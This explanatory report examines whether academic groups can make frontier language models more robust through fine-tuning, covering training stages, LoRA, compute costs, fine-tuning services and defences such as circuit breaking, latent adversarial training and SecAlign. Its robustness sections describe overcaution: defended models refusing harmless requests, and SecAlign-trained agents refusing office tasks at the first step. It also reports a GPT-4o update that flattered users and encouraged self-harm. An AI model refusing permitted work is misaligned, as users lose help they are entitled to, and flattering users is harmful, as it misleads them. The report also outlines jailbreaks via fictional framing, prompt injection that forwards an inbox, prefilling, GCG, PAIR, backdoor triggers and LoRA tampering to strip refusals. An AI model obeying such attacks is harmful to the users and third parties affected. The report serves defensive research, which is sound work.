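# Can academic labs make frontier AI models more robust by fine-tuning them?

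## How language models are trained, and what counts as a robustness gain

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models, called frontier models. They also train these models to refuse some requests, such as help with weapons or malware, and to resist attempts to hijack them. Robustness is how well a model keeps to this intended behaviour when someone tries to make it behave otherwise or trains it further.

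University researchers also work on robustness, but they cannot afford to train a frontier model from scratch. Most of them fine-tune a model that someone else has trained, which means training it a little more on a comparatively small dataset. How much more robust fine-tuning can make the strongest models depends partly on what their earlier training has already determined.

### The stages of training

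Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computation. Developers start from random weights, feed the model trillions of tokens of text and code, and keep adjusting the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, reports that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge, but it may respond to a question with more questions, because a text might continue that way. Developers also leave out some data at this stage (data filtering), mostly duplicates and junk but sometimes material on dangerous subjects.

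Post-training is all the later work that shapes the model's behaviour. It usually begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects example requests with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. The model learns to respond like an assistant. It also starts learning to refuse harmful requests, since some of the examples pair such a request with a polite refusal.

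Preference training uses comparisons between answers instead of example answers. In the standard version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several answers to the same request and people rank them. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second model then learns to predict the rankings, and the developer trains the first model to get high scores from the second, usually with a penalty for differing too much from its original version. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs less compute because it trains on the ranked pairs without a separate scoring model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, reports that people building models for reasoning and agent work often skip preference training.

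Most recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems and programming exercises. The model makes many attempts, a program marks them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) explains that the reward here comes from a fixed rule that compares the output with a reference answer, whereas in training on human feedback it comes from a neural network trained on people's preferences. With either kind of reward, training can only strengthen attempts that the model already makes, as *What Broke & Why* explains.

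Frontier developers publish little about how they train their models, so the best worked example comes from a smaller model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family built at the Allen Institute for AI, whose team released the data and intermediate versions for every stage. The table follows the family's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The shares of safety data come from adding up the safety datasets that the team lists.

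| Stage | Data | Share of safety examples | Safety score afterwards (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text | – | – |
| Midtraining and long-context extension | Some hundreds of billions of tokens, richer in maths, code and long documents | – | – |
| Instruction tuning | About 2.25 million examples | 3.8% | 64.8 |
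| Preference training (DPO) | 200,000 pairs | 5.9% | 65.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts | No category of its own | 68.8, then 83.6 after a longer run |

Pretraining, with the two short stages that follow it, took about 47 days, and post-training about 9. Preference training had the largest share of safety examples but barely changed the score in the last column. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning, aimed at maths, code, instruction following and chat, raised it by almost 15 points. Some safety prompts may have come in with the chat data, so the cause of the increase is unclear. At the least, a model's safety behaviour can change considerably during training aimed mainly at other skills.

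The developer then deploys the model, combining it with other software. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system built around several models. The added software often includes filters that block harmful requests or answers, and developers may monitor use for signs of abuse. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers layering safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring, so that one failure does less damage. A test of a deployed system therefore measures the model and the added software together, and the model can look better or worse when tested without that software.

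### LoRA, and who can change the weights

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way round this. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction beside them. Take one weight matrix W₀, which turns an input a into an output h. LoRA replaces h = W₀a with

h = W₀a + BAa

where B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and only B and A change during training. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner width (the "rank") of 8, a setting used in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

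*LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports that fine-tuning GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, took 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a third of the GPU memory that full fine-tuning needs. The memory saving is much smaller because the frozen weights must stay in memory while the correction trains. Even so, LoRA is a large part of why small groups, including attackers, can fine-tune a big model at all.

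All of this assumes access to the model's weights. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders use it through an app or a programming interface. Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads data and gets access to an altered version without seeing the weights.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference between closed and open-weight models with two examples from OpenAI. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. After outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI went back to the old one. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI also can't rely on filters,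 because anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch them off.

### Four kinds of robustness

"Robust" can mean resistant to quite different things, and a model may do well on one and badly on another.

A jailbreak is an input that a user, acting as the attacker, writes to get a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. For example, a model may refuse to give instructions for making a nerve agent, but provide them when the user asks for a scene in a novel where a chemist explains the procedure to an apprentice. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats this as a failure of consistency, because the harmful intent is the same in both requests and only the framing differs.

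In prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker plants instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise their email, one message tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the assistant does it. The danger grows as models get tools that let them send, buy and delete things.

Tampering means deliberately changing a model's weights to remove a safeguard. For example, someone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it with LoRA on harmful questions paired with helpful answers, so that it no longer refuses. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance is a matter of how much training,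 data and skill the attacker needs.

Ordinary further training can do similar damage without an attacker. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model on its discharge notes and find that the new version answers dangerous questions the old one declined. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, call this safety alignment drift. In their own experiments, training only on harmless examples weakened the safety of instruction-tuned models. Drift can also make a model refuse too much. The relevant measure is persistence, meaning how much of a safety gain remains after later training.

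### Attack success rate, and what to read beside it

The usual measure of robustness to jailbreaks and prompt injections is attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that produce the unwanted behaviour. Researchers turn a set of harmful requests into attacks, send them to the model, and have a judge (a person or, more often, another model) decide from each response whether the attack worked.

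Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons between attack success rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and the judge measures it roughly accurately. Published rates often don't count the same thing. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time on a single try. If the attacker gets 50 independent tries per request and one success is enough, the same attack on the same model succeeds on about 92% of requests.

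*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that the automated judges then in use greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. This was partly because jailbreaks that got past a model's refusals also tended to make it less capable, so it complied but gave useless answers. The paper's scoring method therefore measures how useful the response is to the attacker as well as whether the model refused.

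Even a perfectly measured attack success rate is not enough to show a robustness gain. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, and so does a model too damaged to write a sentence. Researchers who claim a gain therefore also need to report how much capability the model lost and how often it refuses harmless requests.

Needless refusals are easy to miss because they are often triggered by surface cues, and general benchmarks contain few questions with those cues. For example, a model may decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer process because the question contains the word "kill". XSTest checks for this problem with harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) used it to test two jailbreak defences for diffusion language models, a less common design. With either defence, models refused less than 1% of ordinary reasoning, maths and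 coding questions, but their refusal rate on XSTest rose by 8 percentage points with one defence and 16 with the other.

Capability loss can be far worse than that. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested small open-weight models on 97 multi-step office, banking and travel tasks, with and without training against prompt injection. Training with a defence called SecAlign reduced the share of tasks Llama-3-8B completed from 86.6% to 63.9%, and the share Mistral-7B completed from 50.5% to 1.0%. An agent that refuses to act is hard to hijack but useless, and nearly half the time the SecAlign models refused at the first step, before they had read any outside text that could have contained an attack.

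Li and Zhao's conclusion that defence training systematically destroys competence is stronger than their results support. Meta's version of SecAlign, on the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B, finished 85.6% of the tasks. So the loss of competence depends heavily on how the training is done and has to be measured each time. A robustness gain should count only if attack success falls while capability and harmless answers stay more or less intact.

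### What the question can mean

"Can academic labs make frontier models more robust by fine-tuning them?" can mean at least three things, and evidence about one may be of little use in answering another.

Making a frontier model more robust can mean producing a more robust copy of a strong open-weight model. A university group downloads the weights, fine-tunes them and publishes the result. This is the most direct reading of the question and the easiest to test. The original model stays available, so the copy protects only the people who choose to use it. Resistance to prompt injection is still useful, because users want that protection. Resistance to misuse by the users themselves is harder to justify, because someone who intends misuse will choose the original.

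Making frontier models more robust can also mean finding a method that a frontier developer then adopts. In this case the academic model is a test bed, and nobody needs to deploy it. The method has to work on a much larger model and fit into the developer's own post-training, and the developer has to adopt it. A modest result on a small model could therefore matter more than an impressive one that doesn't meet these conditions.

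Making frontier models more robust can also mean directly improving a deployed closed model. Outsiders can try this only if the developer offers a fine-tuning service, which gives them a separate version for their own use. The model everyone else uses stays the same unless the developer changes it.

Researchers lean towards different answers. Some hold that robustness can be added after pretraining, because refusing a request and ignoring a planted instruction are behaviours, and a modest amount of well-chosen training can change behaviour. Others think the decisive choices come earlier, because later training tends to mask what a model learned in pretraining without removing it, so lasting protection has to start with the pretraining data. A third view is that the gains that matter depend on things only developers have, such as records of real attacks, the computing power for large-scale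 reinforcement learning, and control over the filters and monitoring around a deployed model. A person could consistently hold the first view about jailbreaks and the second about tampering.

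## What academic groups can afford, and which models they can alter

The experiments a university group can try depend first on its GPUs, the chips that do nearly all the arithmetic in training. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s, which cost about $1,300 each.

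Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for renting cloud computing. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100s, a common data-centre GPU, at under $200,000. Reserving one from Amazon for five years would cost about $650,000. So academics mostly rely on shared university machines, and some respondents complained of waiting two or three days to use one, or longer before conference deadlines.

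Some pretraining is possible with this equipment. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four A100s could reproduce Pythia-1B, a research model with a billion parameters, in 18 days. That is 72 GPU-days, compared with 192 for the original run, which used 64 GPUs for three days. Most of the saving comes from software that uses the GPUs more efficiently, since the same four A100s would need 41 days on default settings. The 18-day estimate is extrapolated from a few timed training steps, and a real run would probably take a little longer. Larger models take much longer, with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia needing 170 days on the same four GPUs. Only 17% of respondents reported pretraining experiments with models under a billion parameters, while 70–80% used their GPUs for tasks such as fine-tuning, running models and training small ones.

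The survey's percentages are imprecise because it covered only fifty people, recruited through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, and it is now more than two years old. But *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026) still relies on it, and newer figures show a similar pattern. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) collected the GPUs reported in 13,921 papers at three leading language-processing conferences. Among the 2025 papers that gave enough detail, the median hardware had a peak speed of 1,248 trillion operations per second, equal to that of four A100s. About 36% of the papers used one or two GPUs and 12% used nine or more. Company researchers wrote some of these papers and tended to report more hardware, so the median for purely academic work is probably lower.

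Small budgets don't prevent influential research. In Chen and colleagues' data for 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most computing power had 84–90% of the total but only 27–32% of the citations. More computing power does seem to help somewhat. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, also found that papers with more of it get more citations. Citations measure influence on other researchers, though, and a much-cited defence may never reach a deployed model.

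Universities rarely build strong models on their own. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models from 2025, of which companies produced 87 and universities on their own produced one. The research organisation Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, for reasons such as advancing the state of the art or attracting many citations, so the count is not exhaustive, but the gap is far too large to result from how the models were chosen. Developers also did not release the training code for 80 of the 95. An academic who wants to make a strong model more robust therefore nearly always starts from a company's finished model, with limited knowledge of how the company made it.

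### The cost of fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model

Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good worked example because its developers published both the weights and the main training figures. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao et al., 2025) reports that the model has about a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them for any one token, and was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. It uses only a small share of its parameters at a time because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly every layer contains 384 small networks, called experts, and the model selects eight of them for each token.

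A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at 6 × active parameters × tokens, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Each active parameter accounts for about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It accounts for about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. For Kimi K2 this gives

pretraining: 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

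fine-tuning on 50 million tokens: 6 × 32 billion × 50 million ≈ 1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Fifty million tokens is a reasonable size for a safety dataset. It could be 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, not far below the roughly 85,000 safety examples in Olmo 3's instruction tuning. Fine-tuning Kimi K2 on a dataset of this size would take about 300,000 times less computation than pretraining it did. If the model fitted on four A100s running at a third of their peak speed, pretraining would take about 230 years and fine-tuning about six and a half hours.

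The model uses only 32 billion active parameters to process each token, but all its parameters have to be available because the next token may use different experts. Researchers can keep some of them in a computer's ordinary memory, but moving them back and forth can slow training a great deal. The table shows how much GPU memory training takes, based on the exact count of 1.04 trillion parameters.

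| What the GPUs hold | Memory | 80 GB GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, compressed to half a byte each | 0.52 TB | 7 |
| Weights at two bytes each | 2.08 TB | 26 |
| Weights at two bytes plus gradients at four, for full fine-tuning | 6.24 TB | 78 |

Gradients are the numbers that determine which way training adjusts each weight. LoRA needs them only for its small added matrices, so a group using it falls in the middle row of the table instead of the bottom one. The 26 GPUs in that row are a bare minimum, because the weights alone would fill them, leaving no room for the intermediate results of the computation. In practice the group would need at least four machines with eight GPUs each. Four machines would cost about $640,000, at the price of roughly $160,000 each that Khandelwal and colleagues quoted in 2024.

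The four machines would also have to exchange data constantly. In the survey, 41% of respondents had no way to run one job across several machines. One of them called this "a bummer" when fitting models with more than 7 billion parameters, and Kimi K2 is about 150 times that size.

Compressing the frozen weights to half a byte each would make fine-tuning cheaper. A single eight-GPU machine, which some academic groups have, could then hold the model and still have about 120 GB free for LoRA training. But the weights would be less precise, and robustness results on the compressed model might not hold exactly for the original.

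Fine-tuning the largest models also takes a lot of engineering. *Kimi K2* describes how Moonshot spread the weights and gradients over groups of 256 GPUs, split the layers into 16 parts, divided the experts 16 ways, and scheduled the work so that GPUs kept computing while data travelled between them. A PhD student fine-tuning the same model needs a smaller version of this setup, and universities rarely have staff whose job is to build it. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) points out that academic software often stops working when the person who wrote it moves on, and suggests that universities hire research software engineers. A shortage of memory and engineering help, much more than a shortage of processing power, keeps academics from fine-tuning the largest models on their own machines.

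However, the example understates academics' costs in two ways. First, it covers only training on ready-made answers. Reinforcement learning costs more because the model has to write several attempts at every problem. Moonshot built a system that could run more than 10,000 isolated test environments at once, just for the model's attempts at software tasks. Second, the example counts a single training run. A convincing robustness paper might compare four defences and train each three times to rule out luck, which takes 12 runs, and then attack all 12 models. If the paper is about tampering, every attack is another fine-tuning run.

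### Renting the machinery

Since October 2025, researchers have been able to pay Thinking Machines Lab to handle the memory and engineering demands of fine-tuning through a service called Tinker. The user writes the training program on an ordinary computer and decides what data to use and what to reward, while Tinker runs the computationally heavy steps on the company's GPUs. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), post-training had previously meant hiring an infrastructure team, finding GPUs, setting up software and debugging failed runs. The company is promoting its own product, but its account matches what academics complain about. *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, an independent commentary on the launch, counts academic researchers among those most likely to benefit.

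On 12 December 2025, Thinking Machines Lab opened its *Tinker* service to everyone and added Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter reasoning model. A group with no GPUs of its own can therefore now fine-tune a model that would otherwise require at least 26 GPUs.

Tinker charges by the token. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) gives a price of $0.44 per million training tokens for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, from July 2026. At that price, a 50-million-token run would cost $22, and the imaginary paper's 12 runs would cost $264, excluding testing. Huynh was writing for Beam, a cloud company with an interest in the comparison. He estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting GPUs directly for small models, but is cheap for short experiments and for large mixture-of-experts models, which academics can't run themselves.

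Tinker restricts what a researcher can try. It uses LoRA, so it can't retrain all of a model's weights. Sacra's *Thinking Machines*, a profile for investors, lists its basic operations: computing gradients on a batch of data, updating the weights, generating text and saving the result. These are enough to write a new training method that works on the model's outputs, but not one that works directly on activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, as some robustness methods do. Users can download the results, but a LoRA correction only works with the original weights, so running the altered model independently still requires enough memory for the whole model.

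Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Lineup* includes base models, which have only been pretrained, and recommends them to people doing research or running all of post-training themselves. Starting from a base model also matters for robustness research, because a group can then test what happens when safety training comes first or is mixed in with training for other skills, whereas with a finished model it can only add training at the end.

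Even the labour of setting up a run may be getting cheaper. In November 2026 Thinking Machines Lab announced a model called Inkling 2 Small and had it fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter model. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) that Inkling 2 Small wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training methods and fixed its own mistakes. This took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426. The fine-tuned model's prediction error on new data was about 15% lower than the original's. This is one example, chosen by the company and on a small model, and lowering prediction error is much easier than building a defence that survives attack.

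### How close the open models are to the frontier

Access to a trillion-parameter model is less useful if the frontier has moved past it, and open-weight models have grown quickly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), released in July, has 975 billion parameters, and users can fine-tune it on Tinker. Later that month Moonshot presented *Kimi K3* (2026), which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. At two bytes per parameter, its weights would fill 70 GPUs. A group with just enough hardware for Kimi K2 would need nearly three times as much for Kimi K3.

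The best closed models have stayed ahead of the best open ones. In July 2025, Kimi K2 was the top open model on the LMArena leaderboard, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, and was fifth overall. That is close enough for many research purposes. Researchers can find weaknesses in a model's refusals without using the best model, and a defence that works on the fifth-best model is worth considering for the four above it. But the gap matters most for the misuse that worries developers most. If only the strongest closed model can do some dangerous task, academics can't use an open model to measure how well a defence keeps people from using that ability.

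Academics have also tended to use open models much smaller than the largest available. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined more than 250 papers that needed access to a model's weights. Nearly 90% had at least one academic author. Most of the models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough for one GPU or a few. The sample includes 49 papers that used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The study covers only eight selected model families and papers up to 2024, so it can't show what Tinker has changed. It does explain why so much of the evidence about robustness comes from small models.

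### Closed models

Miller and colleagues also looked at 137 papers that used closed models. In almost all of them, the researchers only prompted the model, sending it inputs and studying its outputs. Prompting is enough to find a jailbreak and measure how often it works, but not to train in a defence. Fine-tuning services for closed models narrowly limited what customers could change, and most researchers who wanted to fine-tune used open weights.

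OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages, according to *Deprecations*, the company's public list of services it is retiring. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it stopped accepting them from organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers.

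Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions, along with the models fine-tuned from them, on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last training jobs. A group that has published a result on a fine-tuned GPT-4o will then be unable to check it. Miller and colleagues had already warned that findings about closed models become impossible to replicate once the developer withdraws the version studied.

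This barely changes the prospects for making deployed models safer directly, because fine-tuning customers only ever got a private version of the model. It does more harm to testing, because outsiders could fine-tune a closed model to check whether its safeguards survived further training, and whether a defence developed on small open models also worked on a large commercial one. After January, outsiders will need another way to run either test on OpenAI's models.

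Developers do offer academics other kinds of help. *After the Award* (2026), a paper on academic access to frontier AI, mentions Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program and a version of ChatGPT for academic researchers, among others. US science agencies have also begun partnerships that let researchers use grant money to pay for access to commercial models, according to *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences*. This cheaper access lets a university group run more attacks on a closed model, but not change its weights.

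### Public computing

Governments could fill part of the gap by providing computers, but the sums they announce pay for quite different things. The main US programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), gives researchers access to computing power, data and models. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that the NAIRR pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years. That figure doesn't show how many GPUs each team got, or for how long.

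The next stage includes a NAIRR Operations Center, with $35 million over five years from September 2026. The money is for running the programme, so the GPUs have to come from elsewhere. The same sum would buy around 200 machines with eight A100s each at the survey's 2024 prices. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* asks whether researchers at poorer institutions will know how to use national resources at all, a problem that coordination could help with but more GPUs wouldn't solve.

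Britain and Switzerland have funded large computing clusters that academics can use. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has more than 5,000 GPUs. A Swiss researcher told Khandelwal and colleagues that the country's universities would soon share 1,000 H100s, a faster successor to the A100, but they checked and found that the number was 10,000. Moonshot's training setup for Kimi K2 needs at least 256 GPUs of a similar kind, so a Swiss group with less than 3% of that cluster could retrain all of the model's weights rather than use LoRA. The group would still need engineers who could run the job, and a large enough share of a cluster that the country's other universities also want to use.

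## The case that robustness can be added by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can't teach a model much about chemistry or computer security, but making it more robust may not require new knowledge. A model that has read trillions of tokens has seen plenty of text about bombs, fraud and malware. It has also seen countless emails and documents containing instructions meant for someone else. The case for fine-tuning such a model rests on three premises:

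1. The pretrained model already has the knowledge it needs to recognise a harmful request or a planted instruction.
2. A modest amount of training can attach the right response to what the model recognises, and the model will respond the same way to attacks it never met in training.
3. This takes little computing power and costs little in lost capability or needless refusals.

If all three are true, a university group with an open-weight model can do the work itself.

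Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, found some of the best evidence for the first premise in a side experiment. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, complied with 58% of their undisguised harmful requests. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell harmful answers from ordinary ones. Whenever the probe flagged a token as harmful, a refusal replaced the answer. This reduced the average attack success rate over five tests from 80.6% to 19.0%. The simplest probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations, so the difference between harmful and harmless text must already have been easy to find there. The attackers didn't know about the probe, and those who did would probably succeed more often, but the activations clearly contained information that the model wasn't using to refuse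 harmful requests.

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for planted instructions. Adding one worked example to the prompt, showing an assistant ignoring a planted instruction, cut the success rate of hand-written attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 51% to 0.5%. The weights were unchanged, so the model could already tell planted instructions from genuine ones. The same example helped the older Llama-7B much less (75% to 45%). That model had only had light instruction tuning, so some of the relevant ability may come from a company's post-training and not from pretraining alone.

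### Circuit breaking

Ordinary refusal training changes how a model begins its answer. If an attacker gets past the refusal, the model can still write the harmful answer. Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues introduced, is meant to make the model unable to complete that answer.

The method works on activations. At each layer, a token's activations form a long list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow pointing in some direction. Zou and colleagues call this the model's representation of the text so far. They freeze one copy of the original model and train a second copy with LoRA on two sets of examples. The first contains harmful requests and answers, written by a model without safety training. The second contains text the model should handle as before, such as ordinary conversations and harmless questions with alarming words in them.

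At every training step, both copies process examples from each set, and the training program computes two losses:

L_break = max(0, cos(r_original, r_new)) on harmful examples

L_retain = ‖r_original − r_new‖ on ordinary examples

r_original and r_new are the two copies' representations of the same text. Their cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Minimising L_break turns the new representation of harmful text until it is at right angles to the old one, and the max stops training from pushing it further. L_retain is the distance between the two representations, so minimising it keeps the new representation of ordinary text close to the original.

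The total loss is a weighted sum that changes during training:

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_break + α(t/2T) · L_retain

where t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and α sets the overall scale. At first nearly all the weight is on breaking the harmful representations. By the end the two losses count equally.

If an attack then gets the model to begin a harmful answer, the later layers receive activations they can't use, and the text typically turns into nonsense. The model doesn't need to recognise the attack, because a recipe for a nerve agent looks much the same whether the attacker got it with a story, a foreign language or a string of gibberish. Training on the recipe should therefore protect against all three.

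Models that already refuse harmful requests need an extra step. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuses most of them, so training it on harmful requests paired with their answers might mainly disturb its representation of refusing. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from some examples, leaving only the harmful answers. They also added correct refusals to the ordinary set to preserve the model's ability to refuse.

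Training took 150 steps of 16 examples each, or 20 minutes on one A100. Zou and colleagues then tested the models with direct requests and nine kinds of attack. The average success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. One attack, prefilling, writes the first words of the harmful answer for the model, which is easy with any open-weight model. It worked 84.9% of the time on the original Llama-3-8B and 3.3% after training. The most successful attack after training was PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. It still worked 23.3% of the time on Mistral-7B.

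Capability fell only slightly. Llama-3-8B's average on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks fell from 68.8% to 68.3%, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions, fell from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10. An earlier defence, R2D2, had reduced the average attack success rate on Mistral-7B only to 31.7%, and had lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 7.60 to 6.00.

Needless refusals increased more. Zou and colleagues tested the models on 500 harmless requests from real conversations with ChatGPT. Llama-3-8B refused 2.2% of them before training and 6.2% afterwards, while Mistral-7B went from 2.0% to 3.4%. The new rates were still low by the standards of 2024, when Claude 3 Opus, a leading closed model, refused 20.6% of the same requests. But a developer with hundreds of millions of users would notice an extra four refusals per hundred harmless requests.

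The method also worked outside plain text. On a version of Mistral-7B that accepts images, it reduced the success rate of attacks using doctored images from 91.0% to 14.3%. When the attacker forced Llama-3-8B to begin its response with a call to the relevant tool, the method reduced its compliance with 100 harmful agent tasks from 82% to 14%.

These results support the second premise more clearly for new attacks than for new kinds of harm. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, protection in another category depended largely on how similar the two were. Training only on cybercrime protected other categories less well than training on a broad category of illegal activities. Someone using the method therefore needs to know in advance roughly what the model should never write.

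### Latent adversarial training

Another approach, called adversarial training, is to attack the model during training and teach it to behave well anyway. Researchers have long used it on image classifiers. It is slow for language models because text is made of separate tokens, which an attacker can't adjust gradually. GCG, the standard attack method, uses gradients to guess which tokens to swap and then tries many of those swaps. According to Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, this takes over 30 minutes per example.

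Latent adversarial training changes a model's activations instead of its input text. Activations are continuous, so gradients show directly how to adjust each number to make the model misbehave. Stephen Casper and colleagues at MIT developed an early version for language models, which searched for any change that made the right answer less likely. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024), with Casper as senior author, aimed the attack at a particular harmful answer.

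Each training example has a harmful request x, a good answer c (a refusal) and a bad answer r (compliance). Training alternates between an attacker and the model. The attacker adds a disturbance δ to the activations and chooses it to minimise

L_attack = −log P(r | x, δ) − log(1 − P(c | x, δ)), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The first term gets smaller as the bad answer becomes more likely, and the second as the good answer becomes less likely. The limit ε matters because a large enough disturbance could make any model output anything. The model's weights then change to minimise the opposite loss, with the disturbance still in place:

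L_model = −log P(c | x, δ) − log(1 − P(r | x, δ)) + L_benign

The last term uses ordinary conversations without any disturbance. In the experiments with Llama-3-8B, it penalised the model for predicting different words from those the original model predicted.

The disturbances apply only to the request's tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues got the best results by adding them at four layers spread through the model. Their full method also disturbed the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before it reaches the first layer. Small open-weight models generated the harmful requests and both kinds of answer, so the team didn't need people to write them.

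The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The middle column is for a model trained on the same good and bad answers, but without any disturbance.

| Measure | Original | Refusal training alone | Full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR attack success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling attack success | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG attack success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many examples of compliance in the prompt | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
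| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Refusal training alone produced much of the improvement, but left the model more vulnerable to PAIR than before. The full recipe improved resistance to every attack, but lowered the model's general knowledge score by 2.5 points. The attack success rates may be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues checked the automated judge by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the successes it reported were not real. They also found jailbreaks that still worked. In one, the user asked about the history of Molotov cocktails for a school project and then asked how to make one.

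Every training run with this method took less than 12 hours on a single A100 or H100. R2D2, which searches for attacks in text, needed eight GPUs. On Llama-2-7B, Sheshadri and colleagues matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, using about 1/36 of the GPU time.

They also tried the method on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model and that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. They took five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers after a trigger, and tried to remove the behaviour without knowing the trigger. A separate model scored the answers for safety. With one of the triggers in the input, the score was −6.95 originally, −1.27 after preference training and 2.78 after preference training with latent attacks. Without the trigger, this last model scored 3.92, so it had lost most of the harmful behaviour even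 though its training never included the trigger. This fits the second premise well, since a defence that works only on attacks its designers have seen would have failed here.

### SecAlign and its shortcut

Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training mainly defend against users who want harmful answers. SecAlign protects users from instructions that someone else has planted in a retrieved document, and it needs no judgement about harm. The model should follow the user's instruction and treat everything in the document as material to work on, even if a planted instruction is harmless.

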